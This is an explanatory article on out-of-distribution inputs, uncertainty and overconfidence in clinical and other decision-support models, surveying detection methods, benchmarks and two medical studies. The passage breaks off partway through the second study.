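# Out-of-distribution warnings and uncertainty in decision-support models

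## What a single score leaves out

A decision-support model is a computer program whose output informs a person's or an institution's decision. Doctors use such models to estimate how likely a patient is to develop heart disease or a scan is to show a tumour, and other organisations use them to sort fraud alerts or complaints by urgency. Most return a point score, which is a single number or risk level with no indication of how far to trust it. A reviewer uses the score to decide what to do or whether to look further.

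These models learn from past cases, called training data, and are eventually given a case unlike any of them, such as a scan from a new machine or a patient with a rare combination of conditions. Such a case is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or an unfamiliar input. The model still scores it, and many systems have no warning, meaning a message or mark that tells the reviewer the score for this input may be unreliable. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that most clinical models give only a single estimate of risk. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist interviewed in Belgium complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

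### From input to score to action

The simplest common model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each recorded fact about the case (age, blood pressure, a test result) by a weight, adds the products to get a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training finds the weights that make the scores fit the recorded outcomes of past cases. A deep neural network puts many layers of such sums between input and score. Both models produce a score for any input in the right format, and neither compares the new case with the past ones.

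A threshold turns a score into an action. Cases that score below a review threshold get a less thorough review, or none. Treatment thresholds work the same way. In 2019, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* reported that British guidelines recommended that clinicians use a model called QRISK2 to decide whether to prescribe statins, with the threshold at a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease.

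When a decision depends on a threshold, a small difference in score can reverse it. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The fitted equation gives a risk of 5.1%, so he has the biopsy. But that calculation does not account for uncertainty in the equation's weights. Refitting the model many times on resampled data and averaging the results gives 4.7%, so he would not have the biopsy. The two estimates are practically the same, but only someone who knew how uncertain they were would see that the decision was close to a toss-up.

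### Four things to keep apart

Suppose a reviewer sees "3%" beside a chest scan. The reviewer might want to know at least four separate things about that scan, and could easily take the number as an answer to all of them.

The 3% is the risk the model assigns to the case. Confidence is the model's stated or computed probability that its own answer is right. If a two-class model answers "no disease", its confidence is 97%, which is just 100% minus the risk and adds no information. Unfortunately, it also makes the all-clear look more confident as the risk score falls.

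Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model is calibrated at 3% if about 3 in 100 of the scans it scores at 3% turn out to show disease. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, treats calibration as the foundation of reliability. This seems right, but calibration is a property of a group of cases and cannot be judged from a single one. A calibrated model may also be of little use. One that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated on that population but would not show which patients were at higher risk.

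Familiarity is how closely an input resembles the training data. A familiar case can have a high risk or one close to 50%, and the score for an unfamiliar case can happen to be correct. Kelly asks that a model's uncertainty rise as inputs move away from the training data, and lists this as a requirement that health systems must verify separately from calibration. The separate check is necessary because, if last year's scans all came from an old machine, excellent calibration on them is no evidence about scans from a new one.

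### Noise in the outcome and lack of data

A score can be uncertain for two different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare tossing a coin with being asked whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may assign 50% to each answer in both cases. A dictionary would settle what the word means but wouldn't help predict the toss. Researchers call uncertainty from noise in the outcome "aleatoric" and uncertainty from lack of knowledge "epistemic". In a decision-support model, epistemic uncertainty comes mostly from a lack of relevant data.

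A single score gives the estimated probability of an outcome but doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is. In an example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow, a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from very little data. Some medical tools report the uncertainty of their estimates. The CRASH calculator for head injuries gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Riley and colleagues observe that if the interval ran from 8.1% to 89.1%, one might doubt whether the model was precise enough to guide the decision. They also expect wider intervals for people who were poorly represented in the training data.

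An interval of this kind shows how much the score would change if the developers had drawn a different sample from the same population, but it does not account for the possibility that the patient comes from a different population.

The two sorts of uncertainty are also harder to separate than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. What counts as noise depends on what the model records. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes that separate completely once a second measurement is added. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have used the two words for several distinct mathematical quantities, and so have attributed results about one quantity to another. They propose defining uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, given the model's beliefs, which means that people with different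 stakes should measure it differently. They add that those beliefs are not generally guaranteed to match reality. This caveat applies fully to unfamiliar inputs, because a model computes its uncertainty with the same machinery that produced the score.

Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty also overlap in practice. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (2025) reports that estimators of outcome noise detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimators meant to measure a model's lack of knowledge. A displayed label such as "epistemic uncertainty: low" therefore deserves some suspicion.

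For someone building a system, the most practical objection is to the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample with two kinds of case, A and B. All the training data come from A, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In B, a hidden switch fixes the outcome. A million more A cases leave the probability of either outcome in B at exactly 50%, while a single B case reveals the outcome. Drawing a small share of the data from B may not help much. In a noisier version of the example, where B cases make up one in 10,000 of the data, 5,000 training cases still leave at least a quarter of the original uncertainty. Similarly, another year of scans from one machine may do almost nothing to reduce uncertainty about scans from another.

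### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model meets in use and the data it was trained on. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) defines it as a difference between use and training in P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y. That distribution can be factored as P(y|x)P(x) or as P(x|y)P(y), and the difference can lie in any of these terms. The names for these kinds of shift vary a good deal between authors.

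| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x) | A hospital buys new scanners and its images come out sharper. |
| Prevalence shift, or label shift | How common the outcome is, P(y) | A model that learned from specialist-clinic patients now scores the general public. |
| Conditional shift | How the outcome shows in the inputs, P(x\|y) | The same tumour looks different in a population that the training data lacked. |
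| Concept shift | What a given input implies, P(y\|x) | A new guideline widens the definition of the disease. |

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe kind of shift. It is also hard to detect from inputs, because the scans may look exactly as they did before. Prevalence shift poses a similar problem, since each patient can look ordinary while the mix of patients has changed. Statistical tests can sometimes tell the kinds apart. The method in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) adjusts for prevalence and then tests whether a difference remains, which would point to a change in the images. But *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the kinds occur together more often than not. For example, a new clinic with new equipment and sicker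 patients would bring at least two at once.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar data. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 skin-lesion challenge in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set closer to the variety seen in clinics. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly hard. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on external data. These systems are older, and newer ones may well do better, but in 2026 Kelly still listed performance that degrades silently when the data shift among the recurrent failures of clinical AI.

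A shift in the population, known as drift, and a single unfamiliar input call for different responses. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the remedy for drift is to retrain or withdraw the model, whereas a single unfamiliar input can appear while the model is working well on everything else. It is then sensible to handle only that input differently. The model might abstain, which means giving no score, or the system might defer, which means passing the case to a person because the model's output may be unreliable.

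### Why a classifier can be confident far from its data

A model's confidence often does not fall as inputs become less like its training data, partly because of how classifiers produce probabilities.

A classifier first computes one raw output per class, f₁ to f_K. A function called softmax then converts these into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

The class probabilities always add up to one. A model with the classes "tumour" and "no tumour" must therefore divide 100% between them, even when the image is a photograph of a car park, because it has no option for "neither". It could still assign 50% to each class, which would be a fairly good answer here, so this constraint alone does not produce overconfidence.

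The second ingredient is the network itself. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) builds on the fact that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear inside each. Almost any input, if multiplied by larger and larger factors, eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From there, each raw output changes at its own constant rate. Unless two rates tie exactly, the gap between the top class and the others keeps widening, and softmax depends only on the gaps. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives 95.3% confidence, a gap of 6 gives 99.75%, and a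 gap of 12 gives 99.9994%. Confidence therefore approaches 100% as the input moves farther from the training data.

Dividing a classifier's raw outputs by a constant is a standard way to calibrate it. A ReLU network calibrated this way can still become almost certain of a wrong answer, only further from its training data, so calibrating on familiar cases doesn't protect against overconfidence on very unfamiliar ones. This problem depends on the network's architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that networks which score an input by its closeness to stored examples approach equal probabilities for every class when the input is far from all of those examples.

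The theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel values are limited, so Hein and colleagues tested what happens within those limits. They scaled up random noise until networks reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of these meaningless images. The results were less extreme for less contrived inputs. A network trained on ten classes of everyday objects and animals averaged 95% confidence on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Extra training on noise cut confidence on the house numbers to 26%, but confidence stayed at 76% on images from a closely related collection with different classes. That is discouraging, because the unfamiliar cases that reach a hospital will mostly resemble familiar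 ones.

Two later papers, both from 2023, address how networks behave on inputs far from their training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* adds an extra class to softmax, which provably comes to dominate the original classes far from the data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that on images and text, predictions for increasingly unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the average of the training labels. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, so that its fixed constants largely determine the output. They saw the pattern across eight datasets but found exceptions, such as inputs altered by an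 attacker, and say they cannot yet predict when it will hold.

A drift towards the training average is reassuring in a model that chooses between ten equally common classes, but it may be the opposite in a model that detects something rare. This is an inference from the finding, and the paper does not test it. Suppose 2% of the training cases needed action. The score would then drift towards 2%, which is below both the 5% biopsy line and the 10% statin line. The reviewer would see a low-risk case, although the model had in effect stopped using the input. Linear extrapolation can also produce a low-risk score, or a very high one, depending on the direction in which the input is unusual.

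### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated output in place of one's own search and judgement. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not flag the case. For example, a radiologist spends only ten seconds on a scan because it scored 3%, and misses the shadow. In a commission error, a person acts on the system's output despite other available evidence against it, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because of a high score although earlier scans had already explained the mark. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

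Falsely low scores on unfamiliar inputs lead to omission errors, which are harder to notice than errors such as a needless biopsy because a case that nobody looked at leaves little record. When a review threshold keeps such a case off the reviewer's list, even a careful reviewer has no chance to catch the error.

### An invented example: 10,000 cases a week

In this invented example, an office receives 10,000 cases a week, of which 200 need action. A model scores them all and refers the 1,000 highest-scoring cases for review. For simplicity, the reviewers recognise every case they see that needs action. Of the 10,000 cases, 300 are unlike the training data.

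| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Need action | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Referred for review | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Need action, and referred | 153 | 12 | 165 |
| Scored low, not reviewed | 8,750 | 250 | 9,000 |
| Need action, but scored low | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Share of low-scored cases that need action | 0.19% | 7.2% | 0.39% |

The model finds 165 of the 200 cases that need action, or 82.5%, which a manager might well accept. But it finds 90% of the familiar ones and only 40% of the unfamiliar ones, so the same low score carries a different risk in each group. About one in 515 low-scoring familiar cases needs action, which makes leaving them alone defensible. Among low-scoring unfamiliar cases, the rate is about one in 14. Only 3% of the week's cases are unfamiliar, yet they account for 18 of the 35 misses.

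A calibration check may not reveal any of this. If the model gave every low-scored case a risk of 0.4%, the outcome would occur in 35 of the 9,000 cases, close to the 36 predicted. But the predicted risk would be about twice the actual rate for familiar cases and about one-eighteenth of the actual rate for unfamiliar ones.

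## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

In the invented office, 18 of the 30 unfamiliar cases that needed action got low scores, and nothing in those scores marked the cases as unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rates how unfamiliar an input is, so that the system can handle unfamiliar inputs differently. Most detectors are "post hoc", meaning they compute the rating from an existing model's outputs or internal values, so a builder can add one without retraining the model.

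### Choosing what to detect

The builder first has to decide which inputs the detector should catch. An input may fall outside the intended use, as when a technician sends a child's X-ray to a model for adults. A field may be missing or corrupted, such as a blood pressure entered as 1,200. A case may belong to a class the model doesn't have, which researchers call a semantic shift. Or the builder may want to catch every input on which the model will be wrong, even those that look ordinary.

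A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs will not necessarily detect errors. A model trained on adult X-rays may read a 17-year-old's correctly but miss a faint fracture in a typical 40-year-old's. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore proposed judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. They call inputs that the model cannot handle "out-of-model-scope". In their experiments, the best monitor for detecting unfamiliar data was not reliably the best for detecting errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) takes the same view of aircraft landing systems, and calls out-of-distribution detection a rough proxy for model errors at best.

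A builder can also monitor what happens inside the model. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, lists the input, the output and the internal representation of the situation as separate things to monitor, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The paper proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features it should be based on are absent. This could catch cases where an image looks valid but the model's confident output has no sound basis.

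### Range and completeness checks

The simplest detector is a list of rules. For each field, the builder records the unit, the permitted range and whether the field may be blank. The system checks every new case against the list before scoring it. Some limits come from the intended use (age 18 or over) and others from the training data, such as its highest and lowest values. For a scan, the rules can cover the body part, the resolution and the machine named in the file.

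Many systems replace a missing value with the training average before the model runs. If the check for unusual inputs comes after that step, a patient with no blood test appears to have a typical result.

Rules of this kind can give the reviewer a specific reason, such as "patient is 9; model covers adults". They are enough to flag a child's X-ray if the age is recorded correctly. But rules that check one field at a time miss unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary on their own, and they cannot check the content of an image.

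### Scores computed from the model's outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Their method, maximum softmax probability (MSP), takes the probability of the top class:

s(x) = max_k p_k

A low probability for the predicted class suggests an error or an unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that this probability is misleading when viewed in isolation, which is consistent with the overconfidence described in the previous section. But the method only requires that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower probabilities than familiar ones.

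In a two-class risk model, confidence that a case is low-risk rises as the risk score falls. Under maximum softmax probability (MSP), the cases with the lowest scores therefore appear most like the training data, which is a problem because nobody reviews those cases.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the raw outputs f₁ to f_K before softmax converts them. In its simplest form it is

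E(x) = −log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

and a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Outputs of 10 and 7 have the same gap as outputs of 3 and 0, so softmax gives 95.3% for both. Their energies differ, at −10.05 and −3.05. If training cases usually produce large outputs, energy marks the pair 3 and 0 as suspicious, whereas MSP treats both pairs alike. This should help where unfamiliar inputs weaken the signals inside a network, the pattern that Kang and colleagues found. It should fail where an extreme input pushes the top output ever higher, as can happen in Hein and colleagues' theorem, because energy then keeps falling.

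Neither formula can detect unfamiliar inputs for a model with a single output, such as a logistic regression. If two inputs both score 3%, any rating calculated from the score alone will be the same for both, even if only one resembles the training data. A detector for such a model has to use the inputs themselves.

### Distances from the training data

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the centre of a group, and takes account of how the measurements vary together. With two measurements the calculation fits on a few lines. Let a and b be the case's deviations from the group average, in standard deviations, and r the correlation between the measurements. The squared distance is

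d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose a clinic's training data contain healthy patients with an average blood pressure of 130/80 and ill patients with an average of 145/90. In both groups, the standard deviation is 15 for the upper reading and 10 for the lower, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.8. Two new patients arrive, one with 160/100 and one with 160/60.

For the patient with 160/100, the deviations from the healthy average are both 2, so the squared distance is (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36, or 4.4. The deviations from the ill average are both 1, which gives (1 − 1.6 + 1)/0.36, or 1.1. The detector uses the smaller value, 1.1, so this patient looks similar to the training data.

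For the patient with 160/60, the deviations are 2 and −2 from the healthy average and 1 and −3 from the ill average. The squared distances are (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36, or 40, and (1 + 4.8 + 9)/0.36, or 41.1. Even the smaller is extreme, because if each group followed a normal distribution, only 5% of its members would have a squared distance above 6.0. Yet every reading is within two standard deviations of the healthy average, so a range check would probably pass both patients.

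For a neural network, detectors usually apply the same calculation to features, the values in the last layer before the outputs. A typical image network has about a thousand of them. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the steps:

1. Run the training cases through the network and record the feature vector φ(x) of each.
2. Compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, from the cases' deviations from their own class averages.
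4. For a new case, compute (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) for each class and keep the smallest result.

The method assumes that the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate this assumption badly, mostly because the lengths of their feature vectors vary far too much. Inputs with short feature vectors are then rated as familiar, whatever they show. All-black or single-colour images often have short vectors, so a detector can fail to flag the output of a broken sensor. Müller and Hein correct for this by dividing every feature vector by its length before step 2. On one network, the unadjusted method failed 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, and the adjusted method failed none.

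Nearest-neighbour detectors store the feature vectors of the training cases and rate a new case by its distance to the k-th closest one. They don't assume a normal distribution, so they suit classes that form several clusters, but the system must keep the vectors and search them for every new case. Like detectors that do assume a normal distribution, they depend on what the network has learned to represent. If two scans differ in a way that never mattered for the training task, their features may be nearly identical.

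### Disagreement between models

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The networks make similar predictions on inputs like the training data, because that data constrains them all. They may extrapolate differently on unfamiliar inputs, and the detector measures how much their predictions differ.

The usual measure of disagreement between the networks is mutual information, which is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. If two networks both give a 50% risk, the average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If the networks have learned incompatible rules and one gives 99% while the other gives 1%, the average is still 50%, but each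 separate entropy is only 0.08 bits and the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

Training several networks takes a lot of compute. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network by running the same input many times, each time with a new random selection of units switched off.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers test a detector by giving it a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and comparing its ratings of the two groups. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

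AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, but a working system uses only one, so papers usually also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR@95. The name is easy to misread because "positive" means familiar in most of this literature. FPR@95 is therefore the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. These are missed detections, whereas false alarms are the 5% of familiar inputs that the detector rejects.

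In the office with 9,700 familiar and 300 unfamiliar cases a week, this cut-off would produce 485 false alarms whichever detector it used. A detector with an FPR@95 of 1.2% would miss about 4 of the 300 unfamiliar cases, and one with 65% would miss 195.

### Results on near and far inputs

Researchers divide unfamiliar inputs into near ones, which resemble the training classes, and far ones, which do not. Most work on images uses ImageNet-1k, a collection with 1,000 everyday classes, as the familiar data. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes the OpenOOD benchmark as pairing ImageNet with two sets of near inputs and three of far inputs.

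In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on these and other sets, and added a harder one. They searched ImageNet's validation images for labelling mistakes and kept 655 that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. The table gives the best detector's result on each set for the network that classified ImageNet most accurately.

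| Unfamiliar images | Kind | Missed at FPR@95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near, from ImageNet itself | 65.0% | 0.842 |

Here, an AUROC of 0.842 corresponds to missing nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. The figures also overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because nobody installing one knows in advance which of the 21 will suit the inputs it receives. However, several of the older test sets bias the figures downward, because they contain some images that do belong to ImageNet classes and lower a detector's score for correctly accepting them.

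The choice of detection method matters less than how well the method suits the network. Across 44 networks and the five OpenOOD sets, Müller and Hein found average miss rates of 53% for MSP and energy, 49% for nearest neighbours, 43% for the Mahalanobis distance and 35% for their adjusted version of it. But the unadjusted Mahalanobis distance had a miss rate of 20% on one network and 96% on another. Builders should therefore test several detectors on the model they will deploy.

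Large foundation models, which developers pretrain on very broad data, have not solved the problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a network with 6.7 billion parameters on the mislabelled images, and it missed 64.4%, barely better than the 65.0% in the table. They also tried vision-language models, which compare a picture with written class names. Given only the ImageNet names, the best of these missed 71.8%. Adding names of lookalike categories that a language model had suggested reduced this to 51.3%, and adding the true names of the unfamiliar objects reduced it to 6.0%. These models could tell the objects apart, but only when given relevant names. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), also a vision-language method, shows the familiar gap between datasets, missing 60.9% on NINCO and 18.2% on Textures.

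*ICONIC-444* (2026) provides an industrial example, which is closer to what a decision-support model encounters. In a task built around almonds, the detector with the best average performance accepted 93.4% of rye flakes and 79.4% of blanched peanuts as familiar. When the cut-off was set to accept 99% of familiar inputs instead of 95%, most methods failed to flag over 30% of even the unfamiliar images that were supposedly easy to detect.

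Results on data other than images are sparser and less consistent. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues) reports high accuracy for Mahalanobis and related detectors on health models that use images, lung sounds and motion data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, and the strongest averaged 0.531. Discarding the inputs rated most suspicious still removed large errors somewhat more often than discarding inputs at random. Materials data differ from patient records, but these results are a reason not to assume that detectors that work on images will also work on tables of numbers.

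### Benchmarks that flatter or slander a detector

Some detectors learn from examples of unfamiliar data, and researchers commonly test them on further examples from the same source. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, instead tested on whole datasets left out of the detector's training. The AUROC of a simple linear detector fitted to network features fell from 0.989 to 0.917 on ImageNet, and from 0.945 to 0.747 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Most of the detector's apparent skill came from recognising a particular dataset. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than a score that used no unfamiliar data, which reached 0.808. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no harm.

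A builder who fits a detector on scans from hospital B should test it on scans from hospital C before anyone trusts its results.

Errors in a benchmark can make a detector look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of office documents, far below chance. The benchmark labelled memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos, and the familiar data used to fit the detector also included them. The benchmark therefore counted it as an error when the detector correctly rated memos as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the same detector reached 0.911.

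### Why density models can prefer foreign images

A seemingly more direct method is to train a density model to learn p(x), how probable each input is under the training distribution, and flag improbable inputs. However, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), among others, showed that such models can rate unfamiliar kinds of images as more likely than the kind they learned from.

Even a perfect density model can assign higher density to foreign images than to the images it was trained on. Suppose each training image has 1,000 independent, normally distributed pixels with mean 0 (mid-grey) and variance 1. The log density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. That sum is about 1,000 for a typical training image, so its log density is the constant minus 500. For foreign images with half the contrast, the sum is about 250 and the log density is the constant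 minus 125. Their density is therefore higher by a factor of about e^375. A plain grey image has the highest density of all, although the training data would almost never contain one.

Density is probability per unit of volume. There is only one plain grey image but an enormous number of speckled ones, so together the speckled images hold almost all of the probability, even though each has a lower density. Some researchers therefore test whether an input's density is typical instead of whether it is high. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that different notions of typicality can give very different results, and that choosing between them may be arbitrary.

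Their deeper objection is that the probability of being unfamiliar, given x, depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and a density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow the same distribution centred on 2. An exact density model flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A rule that flags only high values reaches 0.92, but only someone who knows where the unfamiliar values lie would choose it. Density also depends on the scale used, so recording a laboratory result as a logarithm can change which patients look improbable.

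### Whether detection can be learned at all

Lee and Kang cite Fang and colleagues (2022) for the theoretical result that there is no general guarantee that a rule fitted against one kind of unfamiliar data will work on another. This is plausible because any useful detector must accept some range of inputs, or it would reject familiar cases too. The next unfamiliar population might fall inside that range, and the familiar data cannot rule this out. In the worst case, its members look exactly like familiar ones, as can happen under concept shift.

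Guaranteeing that a detector will catch unfamiliar inputs requires an assumption about what those inputs will be like, for example that they are some distance from the training data. That assumption is often reasonable for a photograph of a car park sent to a chest X-ray model, but much less so for an X-ray of a rare disease.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Standard detectors use either distance methods, which measure whether an input's features are unusual, or output methods, which measure whether the model is unsure which class to choose. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and that better formulas will not fix this. Either method can therefore be wrong about whether an input resembles the training data.

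A classifier only learns what it needs to separate its classes. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals almost entirely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537. Another experiment tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by training a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, an advantage no real detector has. That classifier still could not separate familiar from unfamiliar examples cleanly on the harder ImageNet tests, and about 5% error remained even with a very large pretrained network.

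When the features contain the difference between unfamiliar inputs and the training data, a detector still has to find it among hundreds of irrelevant dimensions. Choosing the best dimensions for each set of unfamiliar inputs improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the best choice for one set made detection worse on others.

Output methods confuse uncertainty about an input's class with unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate even though the pictures are familiar. MSP and similar methods separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Output methods can also miss unfamiliar inputs when the model assigns them high confidence. In one language task, a model with 96% accuracy on its own data gave such confident predictions on two out-of-distribution datasets that these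 methods missed more than 90% of the examples.

Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. As a model is trained on more familiar data, its parameters become certain and the members of an ensemble stop disagreeing, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew, but it is unclear how far this generalises. In Young's coin-and-switch example, familiar data never settle what happens in the unfamiliar group, so a model that represented this properly would always stay uncertain there. The argument applies most clearly to models for which familiar data determine behaviour on all inputs.

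Training with unfamiliar examples is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. In one experiment, a network was trained to be unsure about a set of outlier images, and its accuracy on blurred or otherwise altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10%. In another, a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines was given an "anything else" class, with cups and skyscrapers as its training examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.

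### Replies to the argument

An imperfect measure may still be useful. Detectors miss few inputs on the easier test sets, where the inputs are very different from the training data, and the adjusted Mahalanobis distance beats the older methods on most networks. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally helps. A hospital that wants to stop knee scans from reaching a chest model does not need a detector that catches every kind of unfamiliar input.

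Balachandran partly answers the criticism with the corrected memo test, which shows that some apparent failures come from the benchmark. But his corrected experiments largely support the criticism. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier that had seen the unfamiliar examples could identify them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The vision-language results also support the criticism, with 6% of unfamiliar examples missed when the names were known and 51% when they had to be guessed.

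For decision support, this suggests handling foreseeable and unforeseen inputs separately. Builders can often name the most likely unfamiliar inputs, such as children, a new scanner, or a form in another language. They can usually obtain examples of these, then use a rule or a dedicated classifier to detect them. Li and colleagues require the examples to resemble what will arrive in use, which is realistic for hazards somebody has thought of. General detectors must handle the rest, and the evidence justifies only modest trust in them for that purpose.

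Guérin and colleagues' position favors looking for errors directly instead of checking whether an input is unfamiliar. Two medical studies from 2026 show how much this choice matters.

### Two medical tests

van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, studied a network that outlines the prostate target area, bladder and rectum on MRI scans, so that staff can aim the radiation. They used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per scan and averaged the mutual information over each scan. The familiar test data were 65 scans from 10 patients, and the unfamiliar data were scans of 10 healthy volunteers. The averages separated the two groups completely.

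The volunteers' scans used a different type of MRI sequence, with visibly different contrast. The volunteers had healthy prostates and had not followed the patients' drinking schedule, which affects bladder size. The authors say that one such dataset cannot support general conclusions. A rule that reads the sequence type from the scan's file might have separated the groups just as well. The result is a good example of detecting an input outside the intended use, but it gives little information about subtler cases.

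The network performed worse on the volunteers. The overlap between its outline of the target area and a physicist's fell from 86% to 65%, where 100% is perfect. But the quality varied widely among the volunteers, and even complete separation of the two groups can't be used to tell which of the volunteers' scans the network outlined badly. To detect errors on the patients' scans, the team used the entropy of each pixel's prediction. At least 70% of wrong pixels had an entropy above 0.10, and at least 97% of correct ones had 0.05 or less.

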